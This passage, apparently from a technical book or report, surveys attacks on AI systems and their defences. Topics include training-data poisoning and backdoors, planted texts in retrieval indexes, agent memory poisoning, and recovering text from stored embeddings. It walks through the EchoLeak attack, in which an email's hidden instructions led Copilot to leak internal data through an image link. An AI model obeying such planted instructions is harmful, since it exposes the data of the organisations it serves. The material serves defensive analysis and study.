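An attacker can easily write 250 documents, but Anthropic notes that getting them into a developer's training data is harder. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to do this with near certainty.

The first attack exploits datasets that consist of web addresses. LAION-400M, for example, lists about 400 million images with captions, and each user downloads the images from the original sites. If a site's owner stops paying for its domain name, anyone can buy the name and serve different images at the old addresses. For $60, an attacker could have bought enough expired domains to control 0.01% of the dataset, or about 40,000 images. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of each of ten popular datasets. The captions stay fixed in the list,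 so this attacker can change only the images.

The second exploits the timing of Wikipedia's published copies. Volunteers undo most vandalism within minutes, but Wikipedia also regularly publishes copies of all its articles for download. The copying software goes through the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can edit an article just before it is copied. The edit stays in the published copy even after a volunteer corrects the live page.

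Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack of this kind on a web-scale dataset. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) describes a cruder attempt by artists on the website ArtStation. After the image generator Stable Diffusion appeared, they protested by uploading images reading "NoAI" to taint future training data.

The expired-domain route is more limited now than in 2023. Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers of all ten datasets, and six added file hashes that let users check each download. The team also supplied a patch for the most popular download tool. The hashes protect only people who check them, and nobody seems to have measured how many do. In May 2025, *AI Data Security*, guidance from the US National Security Agency and its partners, still called both routes viable threats.

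Expired domains are also plentiful. According to TechRadar's *Even dead websites aren't safe*, the security firm Infoblox found that new owners registered an average of 50,400 lapsed domains a day in the first half of 2026. Muzammil, Ansari and colleagues (2026) describe in *Echoes of the Past* how some buyers use these domains to serve malicious content to visitors who trust the old name.

Most text for language models comes from general crawls of the web, where an attacker doesn't need to own a site. Graf and colleagues studied public comment sections and estimated the chance that a planted comment ends up in a training set. They found comments on 3.4% of crawled pages. When they put their own text in place of real comments in saved copies of such pages, 71.9% of it survived the step that extracts plain text, and 5.5% of that survived the quality filters. Multiplied together, this gives

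0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or about 0.13% of pages. To get 250 poisoned pages into the data, an attacker would have to try about 190,000, which automated posting could manage. Advertisements turned out to be useless for this purpose, because a typical crawler saves a page before the advertisements load.

The estimate may be too favourable to the attacker. Only about 23% of the pages with comments let people post without an account, and the researchers posted nothing on live sites, where spam protection might have blocked their comments. The figure of 250 comes from long documents that were mostly gibberish. The planted comments averaged 38 words, and nobody has shown that 250 comments that short would create a backdoor.

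### File hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. Changing a single letter changes the whole fingerprint. With SHA-256, a common method, the fingerprint of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. SHA-256 is designed to make it impractical to construct a second file with the same fingerprint.

Suppose a curator adds a web page to a dataset in January and records its hash. In June the domain expires, and someone buys it and replaces the page with text containing a trigger. A developer who downloads the page in December finds that its hash doesn't match the recorded one and discards the poisoned text.

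Now suppose the attacker posted the same text as a comment on the page a month before the curator found the page. The January hash is then computed from the already poisoned page, so the hashes match in December and the page goes into training. A match proves that the page hasn't changed since January, but not that it was clean then.

Hash checks also reject harmless changes. If a website recompresses its images to save space, they all fail the check, so a dataset limited to files with matching hashes loses material as the web changes. A general crawl usually has nothing to compare pages with, because nobody inspected an original version of each one.

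An attacker who controls the server could replace both a file and its listed hash. To prevent this, the curator digitally signs the list of hashes with a private key, and anyone can use the matching public key to check that the list is the curator's and hasn't changed. The NSA also recommends signing every later revision, checking the dataset's certificate before each training run, and stopping the run for an audit if the check fails. Signing protects stored data well, but it doesn't help if the curator unknowingly signs a poisoned file or someone steals the signing key.

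### Provenance records

Provenance records are more useful after someone finds poisoned data than before. With them, an engineer who finds one poisoned comment can identify everything else from the same site or crawl, and every model trained on it. Without them, she would have to search billions of documents for text she may not know how to recognize.

Provenance is weaker as an advance check, because a poisoned comment can appear on a reputable news site. Graf and colleagues therefore suggest that developers separate readers' comments from the main text and judge them by stricter rules. Attackers can also alter provenance records to disguise poisoned data, as Batzolis and colleagues warn, so the NSA wants signed records that people can add to but not change.

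### Filtering and dilution

In the study by Graf and colleagues, ordinary quality filters removed about 94% of the pages with planted comments, but they removed nearly as many pages with genuine comments. The filters were judging the quality of whole pages, not detecting poison.

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose, which is a strong defence against gibberish. In tests by Graf and colleagues, random characters survived rewriting in only 1.2% of documents. If a developer rewrote every page, an attacker who needed 250 gibberish pages to get through would have to try about 16 million instead of 190,000. But false claims survived in 65.3% of documents, since a good paraphrase keeps the meaning.

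Draganov and colleagues gave the defender an even larger advantage by telling a filtering model which subject the attacker was promoting. The model removed every example that might relate to that subject. They also tried paraphrasing the whole dataset. The planted opinion survived both defences, and the researchers say they don't know which feature of the data carries it.

Filtering is harder still if a small, fixed number of poisoned documents is enough. If an attacker needs 250 documents and gets 2,500 into the crawled data, the filter has to catch more than 90% of them, or more than 99% if the attacker gets 25,000 in. For agents, Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check commands before they run, which works whatever the trigger is.

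The NSA also suggests adding enough clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples, so that the model "forgets" them. This advice came five months before the 250-document experiment, which shows that it fails against a backdoor with a rare trigger. It may still help against general damage or a planted opinion.

### Retraining from a clean copy

Deleting poisoned documents from a dataset does not change a model already trained on them. The surest remedy is to retrain on a copy of the data saved before the poisoning, after checking the copy's signature. This works only if the developer kept such a copy and knows when the poison arrived. If the data was already poisoned when the developer collected it, every signed copy contains the poison, and the developer has to find and remove the poisoned documents before retraining.

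Developers save copies of a model's weights at intervals during training, but restarting from a copy saved before the model read any poison would mean repeating almost the whole run. If 250 poisoned documents are scattered at random through the data, the first one appears on average 1/251, or about 0.4%, of the way through. Restarting from a later copy might work, since 100 documents weren't enough to create the backdoor in any of the models, but Souly and colleagues did not test this.

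Further training on clean data is much cheaper than retraining, but its effect varies so much between backdoors that a developer would need to test the result. Testing is difficult without knowing the trigger, because a backdoored model behaves normally on inputs that don't contain it. There seems to be no public account of a developer discovering a poisoned pretraining set and retraining a large model to recover, so the cost and reliability of doing so can only be guessed.

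## Planted text in a retrieval index

A false text in a retrieval index takes effect as soon as someone asks about its subject, whereas poisoned pretraining data has no effect until a developer trains a new model on it. An attacker also needs far fewer texts to poison an index, and one to five short ones per question are often enough.

### Two conditions for a planted text

Suppose someone wants the insurer's assistant to tell officers, falsely, that the Gruha Suraksha policy covers burst water heaters. The planted text has to be similar enough to the officer's question for the search to return it. Once it is in the prompt, it also has to lead the model to the false answer. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) calls these the retrieval condition and the generation condition.

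Planted text must rank high for a question and also lead the model to the false answer, and these conditions can conflict. A copy of the question matches it best but contains no answer, while a persuasive false statement may rank below legitimate texts. The researchers therefore put a copy of the question in front of a short false statement. They had GPT-4 write about 30 words supporting the false answer, checked that a model given only those words would repeat that answer, and tried again if it didn't. This took between one and three attempts on average. The attacker doesn't need to see the index, the embedding model or the assistant's model, and only has to guess what people will ask.

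The researchers tested the attack on three public collections. Natural Questions and HotpotQA contain 2.7 million and 5.2 million texts from Wikipedia, and MS MARCO contains 8.8 million from the web. For each collection, the researchers chose 100 questions and planted five texts per question. The system fetched five texts for each answer. With Google's PaLM 2 as the model, the system gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions on Natural Questions, 99% on HotpotQA and 91% on MS MARCO. The attacker doesn't have to guess the exact wording of a question. When the researchers reworded the questions, the success rate on Natural Questions fell from 97% to 87%.

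They also tested each piece alone on Natural Questions. When the planted texts contained only the question, the search returned all of them, but only 3% of the answers were the attacker's. When the texts contained only the false statements, the search returned about half of them, and 69% of the answers were the attacker's.

Planted texts have to outrank only the few genuine texts that answer the same question, because texts about other subjects don't compete for a place in the prompt. The planted texts' share of the collection therefore matters little. Five texts are about 0.0002% of the Natural Questions collection. In a copy of Wikipedia cut into 21 million texts, the attack still succeeded on 95% of the same questions. The test favored the attacker, since five planted texts can fill all five places in the prompt and leave the model with no genuine text to read.

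Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, measured how adding correct texts to a collection affects a poisoning attack. For most of their Natural Questions queries, the top five results normally included only one text with the correct answer. When the researchers added more correct texts in two stages, the success rate of the PoisonedRAG attack fell from 62% to 11% and then to 3%. An insurer's system is therefore much harder to fool about an exclusion for water heaters if the exclusion appears in the policy wording, the staff handbook and a dozen decision letters than if it appears in a single clause. Questions about rare cases and recent changes are the most exposed because fewer documents answer them.

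### Newer models and a single planted text

Zhang and colleagues started from 62%, well below the original 97%. They used GPT-4o-mini instead of PaLM 2, which Google had withdrawn, and think the different model settings explain the gap.

Newer attacks use fewer texts. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limits the attacker to one text per question. One version of its attack, CorruptRAG, presents the false answer as a recent update to an older, correct one. In *DenialRAG*, Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026) compared this version with four other single-text attacks on eight models. Their own attack names the correct answer and gives an invented reason for rejecting it. Defences have also improved. In *GuardRAG*, Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a filter that removes suspicious groups of retrieved texts.

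| Test | Model | Attack | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | PaLM 2 | PoisonedRAG, five texts | 97% | 99% | 91% |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | PoisonedRAG | 62% | 81% | 81% |
| Zhurekbay and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | PoisonedRAG, one text | 46% | 46% | 30% |
| Zhurekbay and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | False update, one text | 76% | 91% | 69% |
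| Jiao and colleagues | GPT-5 with GuardRAG | PoisonedRAG, five texts | 0% | 0% | 6% |

The plain PoisonedRAG attack has become less effective, partly because the later test allowed one planted text instead of five. But the false update worked on far more questions with GPT-5.5 than with GPT-4o, an older model, where it worked on 44%, 57% and 36%. A likely reason is that developers want models to accept updates. They build an index to give the model facts that are newer than its training data, and an insurer, for example, needs the model to take account of a notice of amended policy terms.

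Models rank differently under other attacks. A text that simply instructs the model to give the wrong answer succeeded at least 91% of the time on GPT-5.2 but at most 57% of the time on GPT-5.5. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) tested only 15 scenarios, and the number of successes ranged from 7 (47%) with GPT-5.3 to 14 (93%) with Llama 4.

Many of these rates are probably too high, because they count an attack as successful if the false answer appears anywhere in the response, even if the response rejects it. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, planted one text for each of 100 HotpotQA questions. The false answer appeared in 60 responses, but a second model, used as a judge, classified only 35 as endorsing it and nine as unclear. The problem may be worst for planted texts that mention both the correct and the false answer, like the false update, since these can lead the model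 to discuss both.

### EchoLeak and Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an office assistant that answers questions from a user's emails and files. Anyone who knows an employee's address can therefore put text where Copilot will search. In January 2025, researchers at the security firm Aim Security showed that an outsider could use this to extract a company's internal data. They named the flaw EchoLeak, and its official identifier is CVE-2025-32711. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct how it worked:

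1. The outsider sends an employee an email that looks like ordinary business but contains instructions for an assistant.
2. The employee later asks Copilot about some internal matter, and the search fetches the email along with internal documents.
3. The model follows the instructions in the email and writes internal details into the web address of an image in its answer.
4. The employee's software loads the image automatically. Its request carries the address, including the internal details, to the outsider's server.

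The employee doesn't have to click on anything. The attack got past all three of Microsoft's protections. A classifier for malicious instructions didn't flag the email's wording, the link was in a format that Copilot's link filter missed, and the request went through a Microsoft service on the list of permitted sites.

Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, calls the technique an "LLM Scope Violation". Read permissions couldn't have prevented it, because the employee was entitled to read both the email and the internal documents. Willison (2025), in a post under the same title, blames the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and the ability to send data out. An email assistant needs the private data and has to read mail from strangers, so the ability to send data out is usually the easiest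 of the three to remove.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and customers didn't have to do anything. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips embedded images and the type of link used in the attack from incoming external content. Microsoft also reportedly added options to keep Copilot from using external messages in some situations. Excluding those messages is safer, but Copilot then can't answer questions that depend on them. For example, an insurer's assistant that ignored all outside mail couldn't use a policyholder's letter.

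The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) gives EchoLeak a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 and reports no evidence that anyone used it maliciously. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of a prompt injection that extracted real data from a deployed AI product. Their claim may be too strong, because Willison had already seen similar leaks in a dozen products, though they usually required the user to click a link.

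### Filtering by permission before or after the search

The assistant's software can use the access labels on chunks either to exclude forbidden chunks before the search or to discard them afterwards.

Filtering after the search is simple to add to an existing system, but it can leave very little to work with. Suppose an officer may read 5% of the chunks and the search returns ten. If her permissions have nothing to do with which chunks match, the chance that she may read none of the ten is

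0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

or 60%. She will do better with questions about her own claims. But a question like "Have we paid for burst water heaters before?" matches files from the whole company. The assistant may then tell her that it found nothing, even though one of her own files was thirtieth in the ranking. To get ten permitted chunks on average, the software would have to fetch 10/0.05 = 200.

The discarded chunks may also remain in the trace log, where engineers can read them.

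Filtering before the search avoids both problems, because all ten results are chunks that the officer may read. However, a large vector database usually searches by following prepared links from one embedding to its neighbours, rather than comparing the question with every stored embedding. If the filter excludes most of the neighbours, the search may take longer or miss close matches. A separate index for each team solves this, but the insurer then has to store shared documents several times and keep every copy up to date.

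### When permissions change but the index does not

On Monday morning, the insurer suspects fraud in claim 4471 and transfers the file to its investigators. The officer who handled the claim is no longer allowed to read the file, and the document storage system immediately blocks her access.

The officer may still have access to the letter through the index, which relies on labels that the indexing software copied from document storage when it processed the letter. Those labels list the claims team. If she asks the assistant about claim 4471 on Monday afternoon, the search finds the letter, the filter correctly applies the outdated labels and approves it, and she receives an answer from a file she can't open.

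If the software refreshes the labels every midnight, she keeps her access for up to 24 hours, and for 12 hours on average if changes come at random times. The delay can be much longer if the software re-indexes a file only when its text changes. Moving a file to another team doesn't change its text, so the old labels could stay for years.

Labels that name teams instead of people help when the officer leaves a team. If the software looks up her team at each question, she loses access to all the team's files as soon as she leaves. Such labels don't help with claim 4471, because the file moved while she stayed on the same team.

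A more complete solution is to check the user's current permissions in the document storage for each chosen file, just before assembling the prompt. If one check takes 20 milliseconds (an invented but plausible figure), ten checks in a row add a fifth of a second, while ten run at the same time add little more than 20 milliseconds. The insurer can filter by label before the search and then check the results this way. The live check can only remove chunks, so an investigator who gained access on Monday still can't find the letter until the labels are refreshed. Her answer is incomplete for a day, but that is safer than showing the officer the file.

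### Memory that an agent writes itself

Many AI agents save notes for later sessions, such as a user's preferences or the solution to an earlier task, and retrieve the relevant ones when a new task begins. These notes form a retrieval index that the agent writes itself, so an attacker who can't write to the index directly may be able to plant text in it by getting the agent to write it.

Suppose the claims assistant has a memory, and a letter from a repair company states that the insurer has already agreed to pay the company's invoices without inspection. The assistant saves this as a fact about the company. Weeks later, another officer asks about a different claim involving the same company, and the assistant recommends payment. The letter isn't in the prompt, and the saved note may not record that the statement came from the company itself.

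In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), researchers tested attacks of this kind on assistants that people actually use. They got both ChatGPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to store a chosen false memory in 24 of 25 attempts. Storing the memory does no harm until a later task brings it back and the model acts on it, so the chance of the whole attack is a product:

P(harm) = P(stored) × P(fetched, if stored) × P(acted on, if fetched)

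The system is much more likely to fetch a false memory when the later task closely relates to the attacker's goal. In tests where the attacker wanted the agent to take an action, the system fetched the false memory in 94–98% of closely related tasks but only 13–18% of distant ones. The whole attack succeeded in 3–66% of the related tasks, depending on the model, and in at most 5% of the distant ones. When the attacker wanted only to change the model's answers, the whole attack succeeded in 41–74% of related tasks and at most 1% of distant ones. A false note about one repair company is therefore dangerous mainly in claims involving that company, but those may be the only claims the attacker wants to affect.

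Studies of memory poisoning use "success" for different parts of this chain. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), the attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the agent writes the note. A separate rate measures how often those written notes later have an effect. If the two rates were 90% and 50%, the whole attack would succeed 45% of the time. Test conditions also matter. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) discusses an earlier attack that placed its notes more than 95% of the time and succeeded more than 70% of the time on most datasets, but largely under idealised conditions.

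The effect of planted text also depends on the memory's design. In *MemoryDojo* (2026), poison affected all five memory systems tested, but to very different degrees. One of them, Mem0, has a model extract facts from a session instead of saving the text. Planted content entered its memory only about 61% of the time, perhaps because the extraction dropped some of it. In *MemPoison* (2026), poisoned memories shifted 55–67% of responses towards the attacker's goal across ten agents. Notes from other agents or from tools did more damage than notes from users, so outside sources deserve the most suspicion. An insurer could require a person to approve any note based on an outside document, though this would take staff time and the assistant would learn more slowly.

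### What the defences cost

A filter that removes planted texts also removes some honest ones, and a user whose answer was in one of those doesn't get it. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) reviewed 21 published evaluations of defences and found that 12 did not report how often the defence, as deployed, blocked honest texts. Kumar and Sahaym measured that rate for several filters, along with the time each added per question on a desktop computer without a graphics processor.

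| Filter | What it looks for | Honest texts blocked | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate check | Near-identical texts | 3.9% | 0.4 ms |
| RAGDefender | Groups of similar texts | 5.7% | 19 ms |
| TrustRAG, first stage | Groups of similar texts | 24.4% | 125 ms |
| RAGuard | Odd wording or odd similarity to the question | 9.8% | 487 ms |
| Perplexity check | Text that a language model finds improbable | 0.3% | 503 ms |
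| Contradiction check | Texts that contradict each other | 42.0% | 7,258 ms |

The perplexity check blocks few honest texts, but it missed all of PoisonedRAG's own planted texts for Natural Questions because GPT-4 had written them in normal English. The contradiction check adds more than seven seconds and blocks two in five honest texts. A graphics processor would make the checks faster, but they would still block as many honest texts.

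When planted texts are rare, even a moderate error rate means that a filter blocks far more legitimate chunks than planted ones. Suppose the insurer's officers ask 1,000 questions a day, the search returns five chunks for each, and five of these 5,000 chunks are planted. At the measured rate, RAGuard would block about 490 legitimate chunks a day. It missed 19% of PoisonedRAG's texts, so it would catch about four of the five planted chunks. But when Kumar and Sahaym deleted the copied question from the start of each planted text, RAGuard missed 76%, and the search still returned 93% of the texts. RAGuard would then catch about one of the five and still block about 490 legitimate chunks.

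GuardRAG, the filter with the low figures for GPT-5, fetches ten texts instead of five, drops near-copies and sorts the rest into groups with similar embeddings. For each group of at least three texts, it calculates

suspicion = relevance × log(size + 1) / spread

where relevance is the cosine between the question and the centre of the group, and spread is the average distance of the texts from that centre. It then deletes the group with the highest score. Five planted texts that repeat one false claim form a large, tight group close to the question. With a relevance of 0.8 and a spread of 0.3, they score 0.8 × ln 6 / 0.3 ≈ 4.8. Three looser honest texts with a relevance of 0.7 and a spread of 0.5 score about 1.9.

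GuardRAG can also mistake correct texts that agree with each other for planted ones. When Jiao and colleagues added paraphrases of correct texts to a collection without any poison, accuracy fell from 90% to 72%. An insurer's index contains many such texts, because each year's policy wording repeats most of the previous year's. Adding correct texts made poisoning much harder in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, but GuardRAG might delete them. An attacker who knows how GuardRAG works can also vary the planted texts, which raised the attack's success rate from 6% or less to 23% in a test with Llama-2-13B. GuardRAG offers little protection against single-text attacks, because one planted text can't form a group of three on its own.

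Dahal and Xiong found the opposite weakness in a detector that looks for unusual search scores. It caught 59 of 60 successful attacks when one of the fetched texts was planted, but it caught none when five were, presumably because no genuine text was left for comparison. An insurer could run both kinds of filter, but would lose the genuine texts that either one blocks.

Some defences compare the fetched texts with what the model learned in training. In tests by Zhang and colleagues on Natural Questions, TrustRAG cut the success rate of the PoisonedRAG attack from 62% to 5%. Another attack in the same study, Phantom, failed completely even without a defence. Accuracy in that test was 99% without TrustRAG and 82% with it, which gives a rough idea of how much accuracy the defence loses when there is no successful attack to stop. The loss may be larger for private documents. Training gives a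 model plenty of information about the subjects of Wikipedia articles but none about claim 4471, so the model has no basis for telling a false letter about that claim from a true one.

RobustRAG has the model answer from separate groups of texts and then combines the answers by vote, so one planted text can influence only one group's answer. Zhurekbay and colleagues report that, with GPT-5.2, it cut the success rate of a planted direct instruction from 92% to 16% on Natural Questions, but only from 99% to 36% on HotpotQA. Many HotpotQA questions require facts from two documents, and separating the texts makes those facts harder to combine. RobustRAG also needs several model responses for each question, which adds cost, and also adds delay unless they run at the same time.

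Warning the model about unreliable texts takes almost no effort, but the effect depends on the model and the warning. In the tests by Zhurekbay and colleagues, sceptical instructions cut the same attack's success rate on GPT-5.2 from 92% to 16%. Dahal and Xiong tried a different warning with a smaller model, and the share of HotpotQA answers that endorsed the false claim rose from 35% to 61%.

The insurer can avoid much of this filtering by controlling who can write to each part of the index. If the assistant answers questions about coverage only from policy documents that the legal department has approved, a false statement in a policyholder's letter can't affect those answers. The officer may then miss an exception that the insurer granted in a letter, so the assistant should tell her which collection it searched and let her search the claim file separately.

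## Recovering text from stored embeddings

Someone with only read access to a retrieval index can still copy its embeddings. Elaasar and Lopes warn in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026) that an organisation that keeps only embeddings, in order to hold less personal data, may still be holding recoverable text. Experiments since 2023 show that short texts can often be recovered from their embeddings, but much less is known about page-length chunks.

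### Whether the text would fit

An embedding often takes up more bytes than the text it represents. OpenAI's smaller model produces 1,536 numbers, which take up 6,144 bytes at four bytes each. English text has roughly four characters per token and takes one byte per character, so an 800-token chunk needs about 3,200 bytes and a 32-token passage about 128. The embedding is nearly twice the size of the chunk and 48 times the size of the passage. Some databases compress each number to one byte, which still leaves the embedding 12 times the size of the passage.

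An embedding's size shows only that the text would fit. A list of 1,536 copies of the same number also takes 6,144 bytes but contains almost no information. Developers train embedding models to place similar texts close together, not to preserve wording, so finding out how much of the wording survives requires an experiment.

### How vec2text reconstructs a text

In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) reconstructed text from embeddings, an attack known as embedding inversion, using a method they call vec2text. Their attacker has a stolen embedding and can send any text to the model that produced it. Such access is realistic for a commercial model, since anyone can pay to use it.

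In principle, the attacker could embed every possible text and look for a match. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, however, there are 50,000³², or about 10¹⁵⁰, possible texts of 32 tokens. Vec2text makes trained guesses instead:

1. The attacker embeds millions of ordinary passages to get pairs of texts and embeddings.
2. Using these pairs, the attacker trains a small language model to write a text from an embedding. Given the stolen embedding, this model produces a first guess.
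3. The attacker embeds the guess and calculates its cosine with the stolen embedding.
4. A second trained model writes a corrected text. As *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025), a reproduction of the work, sets out, its inputs are the stolen embedding, the guess's embedding, the difference between the two and the words of the guess.
5. The attacker repeats steps 3 and 4 until the cosine reaches 1 or stops improving.

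Morris and colleagues illustrate this with a Wikipedia sentence about the artist Nabo Gass.

| Guess | Date of birth | Place of birth | Occupation | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 August 1974 | Erlangen | artist | 0.85 |
| 2 | 18 August 1954 | Egeland | German painter and glass artist | 0.99 |
| 3 | 25 August 1954 | Ebingen | German painter and glass artist | 0.99 |
| 4 | 25 August, 1954 | Ebingen | German painter and glass artist | 1.00 |

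The third guess lacked only a comma. The attacker can also use the cosine similarity to decide when to stop, because two different texts almost never have the same embedding.

Most of the method's success comes from embedding each guess and comparing it with the target. In one test, the first guess was exactly right for 1.5% of passages, rising to 52% after 50 rounds of correction. A version that corrected its guesses without embedding them reached only 4.2%. Starting from random tokens worked about as well as starting from the trained model's guess.

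The attack also takes little money and computing time to prepare. Embedding five million 70-token documents cost $35 at 2023 prices, and the slowest model took about two days to train on four GPUs.

### Short passages, long passages and clinical notes

The researchers got their best results by keeping several candidate texts in each round instead of one. The table shows these results for GTR-base, a freely available embedding model, and ada-002, an older OpenAI model. Word overlap is the F1 score, which combines the share of reconstructed words that are correct with the share of original words recovered.

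| Embedding model | Average length | Recovered exactly | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-base | 32 tokens | 92.0% | 99% |
| ada-002 | 32 tokens | 60.9% | 96% |
| ada-002 | 81 tokens | 8.0% | 84% |

Exact recovery falls quickly as texts get longer, but word overlap with the original falls slowly. A reconstruction with a few wrong words can still reveal who made a claim and what happened. In tests on other collections, reconstructions of texts of about 127 tokens had roughly 50% to 65% word overlap with the originals.

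Morris and colleagues did not test anything longer than 128 tokens, so their results are weak evidence of how much text vec2text could recover from the insurer's 800-token chunks. But an insurer also embeds short texts. A semantic cache, for example, has to embed each officer's question, and a question such as "Has claim 4471 been paid?" is well within the range of lengths where vec2text works best.

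The team also tested Vec2text on notes from a hospital's intensive-care records. Earlier researchers had replaced the patients' names with invented ones, so the team could measure name recovery without exposing anyone. The team cut each note to 32 tokens and kept only notes containing a name. Vec2text recovered 26% of the notes exactly but 89% of the full names, although its training texts came from Wikipedia.

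Some errors were small, such as the surname "Arntson" becoming "Arpson" in one note. The method was best at recovering general clinical words such as "transferred" and worst at detailed medical descriptions. This pattern is bad for privacy because an attacker may want only a patient's name and a rough account of the treatment.

### Results for current commercial models

Elaasar and Lopes trained vec2text to attack two newer commercial models, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed, along with GTR-base. They used 800 texts of each type, all 60 to 80 characters long. The table shows the share of texts recovered exactly, ignoring capital letters and surrounding spaces.

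| Type of text | OpenAI | Mistral | GTR-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests about health | 47.4% | 31.6% | 14.8% |
| General requests to a chatbot | 24.5% | 18.5% | 11.1% |
| Paraphrases of those general requests | 19.8% | 12.6% | 8.1% |
| Wikipedia | 14.4% | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| Computer code | 9.8% | 7.0% | 6.0% |

These figures are lower than those from 2023, but the newer models are not necessarily safer. Elaasar and Lopes limited their search to five rounds of correction, keeping one candidate per round, and recovered at most 14.8% of texts even from GTR-base, compared with 92% in the earlier study. The two studies also used different training and test texts. In the 2023 tests on ada-002, keeping several candidates raised exact recovery of 32-token texts from 14.8% to 60.9%, so a more extensive search would probably recover more from the newer models too.

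The high figure for health comes from requests containing words like "symptom" or "doctor", not from patient records, and many of these requests may have begun with stock phrases that are easy to reconstruct. The researchers also did not count how many names or numbers they recovered. OpenAI's model had the highest rate for every type of text, but the researchers tested only one attack, with one training run per model, which isn't enough to show that Mistral's model is safer in general.

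Other researchers have reduced what an attacker needs. *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) compares six inversion methods. Two of them, ZSInvert and Zero2Text, need no special training or leaked examples, only the ability to query the embedding model. Another, TEIA, works without access to the model if the attacker has a small set of leaked texts with their embeddings. *Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices* (2026) extends inversion to indexes built from images of pages, so an insurer can't assume that indexing scanned letters as images protects their text.

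### When the attacker doesn't know the embedding model

Vec2text works only with the model that produced the stolen embeddings. Even if an insurer keeps that model's name secret to protect its index, an attacker can narrow the choice by checking the length of the embeddings. Mistral's have 1,024 numbers, and those of OpenAI's two current models have 1,536 and 3,072 by default.

Raelijohn and colleagues found a way to identify the model without seeing any embeddings. Their attacker knows which documents are in the index, as with a public help site, and can see which ones each question returns. The attacker runs the same question through copies of the index built with different models and compares the sets of results using the Jaccard index:

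J = (documents in both sets) / (documents in either set)

If the real system returns documents A, B and C and a copy returns A, B and D, they share two of four distinct documents, so J = 0.5. The attacker rules out that copy's model and continues until one candidate remains. With 13 candidates and three results per question, 1,249 of 7,433 ordinary questions and all 11 random letter strings tested could each identify the model on their own. The method fails if the real model isn't among the candidates. It also fails on private claim files, because the attacker doesn't have the documents needed to build copies of the index.

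*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces vec2vec, a method that translates embeddings from an unknown model into those of a known one. The attacker needs a large set of stolen embeddings and a rough idea of what they represent, such as English text, but doesn't need access to the unknown model or any texts embedded by both models.

The method relies on different models arranging texts in similar ways, even though their coordinates look unrelated. Suppose one model represents two letters about burst water heaters as (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), and another represents them as (−0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8). The coordinates differ, but the cosine between the letters is 0.96 in both models, because the second model's vectors are the first model's vectors rotated by 90 degrees. With thousands of texts, the pattern of similarities can be distinctive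 enough to work out how to map one arrangement onto the other.

Vec2vec trains neural networks to find this fit. It converts embeddings from both models into a shared form and then into either model's coordinates. The training has four goals:

- A separate network should be unable to tell translated embeddings from genuine ones.
- An embedding converted to the shared form and straight back should be unchanged.
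- An embedding translated into the other model's coordinates and back should also be unchanged.
- Texts that were similar before translation should stay similar.

Jha and colleagues tested 20 translations between five text models, using questions and Wikipedia passages. For each translated embedding, they checked which of 8,192 genuine embeddings was closest. In 18 of the 20 translations, the closest embedding was the right one more than 90% of the time. Some pairs of models were so alike that they needed no translation.

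They then tried to recover text from 50 emails from Enron, a bankrupt energy company. For the best pairs of models, a judging model classified the output as revealing information about 80% of the emails. The output contained only fragments. For example, an email about an expense report awaiting approval produced a garbled phrase about an upcoming expense statement. The translation was less reliable for medical records. It found the right record among 8,192 only 1% to 60% of the time when translating between models of different types.

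Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, made the translation much faster. The method groups each set of embeddings into clusters, matches the clusters by how similar they are to one another, then calculates and refines a rotation that places one set on the other. This takes less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, while vec2vec takes one to seven days on a graphics processor. The right embedding was the closest match at least 96% of the time in all 20 translations.

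The attacker's task would probably be harder with an insurer's index than in either study. Both studies trained each translation on two sets of texts from the same collection, but a thief with embeddings of Indian insurance claims may have no similar texts to embed with a known model. Keeping the model's name secret may therefore reduce what a thief can read, but it isn't a reliable defence. Changing the model is also harder than changing a password, because the insurer would have to embed every document again.

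### Hiding data inside embeddings

Embeddings can also carry data out of a company. *VectorSmuggle* (Wanger, 2026) describes a hypothetical employee who can add documents to the index and read its backups. The company scans outgoing files for confidential text, so the employee hides the text by slightly changing the numbers in the embeddings. The backup looks ordinary to the scanner, but an accomplice who knows how the employee changed the numbers can extract the text.

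One way to do this is to treat an embedding's coordinates as pairs and turn each pair by a small angle. In a simple code, a clockwise turn could stand for 0 and an anticlockwise turn for 1. If each pair carries b bits, an embedding with d coordinates can hold at most

⌊d/2⌋ × b bits

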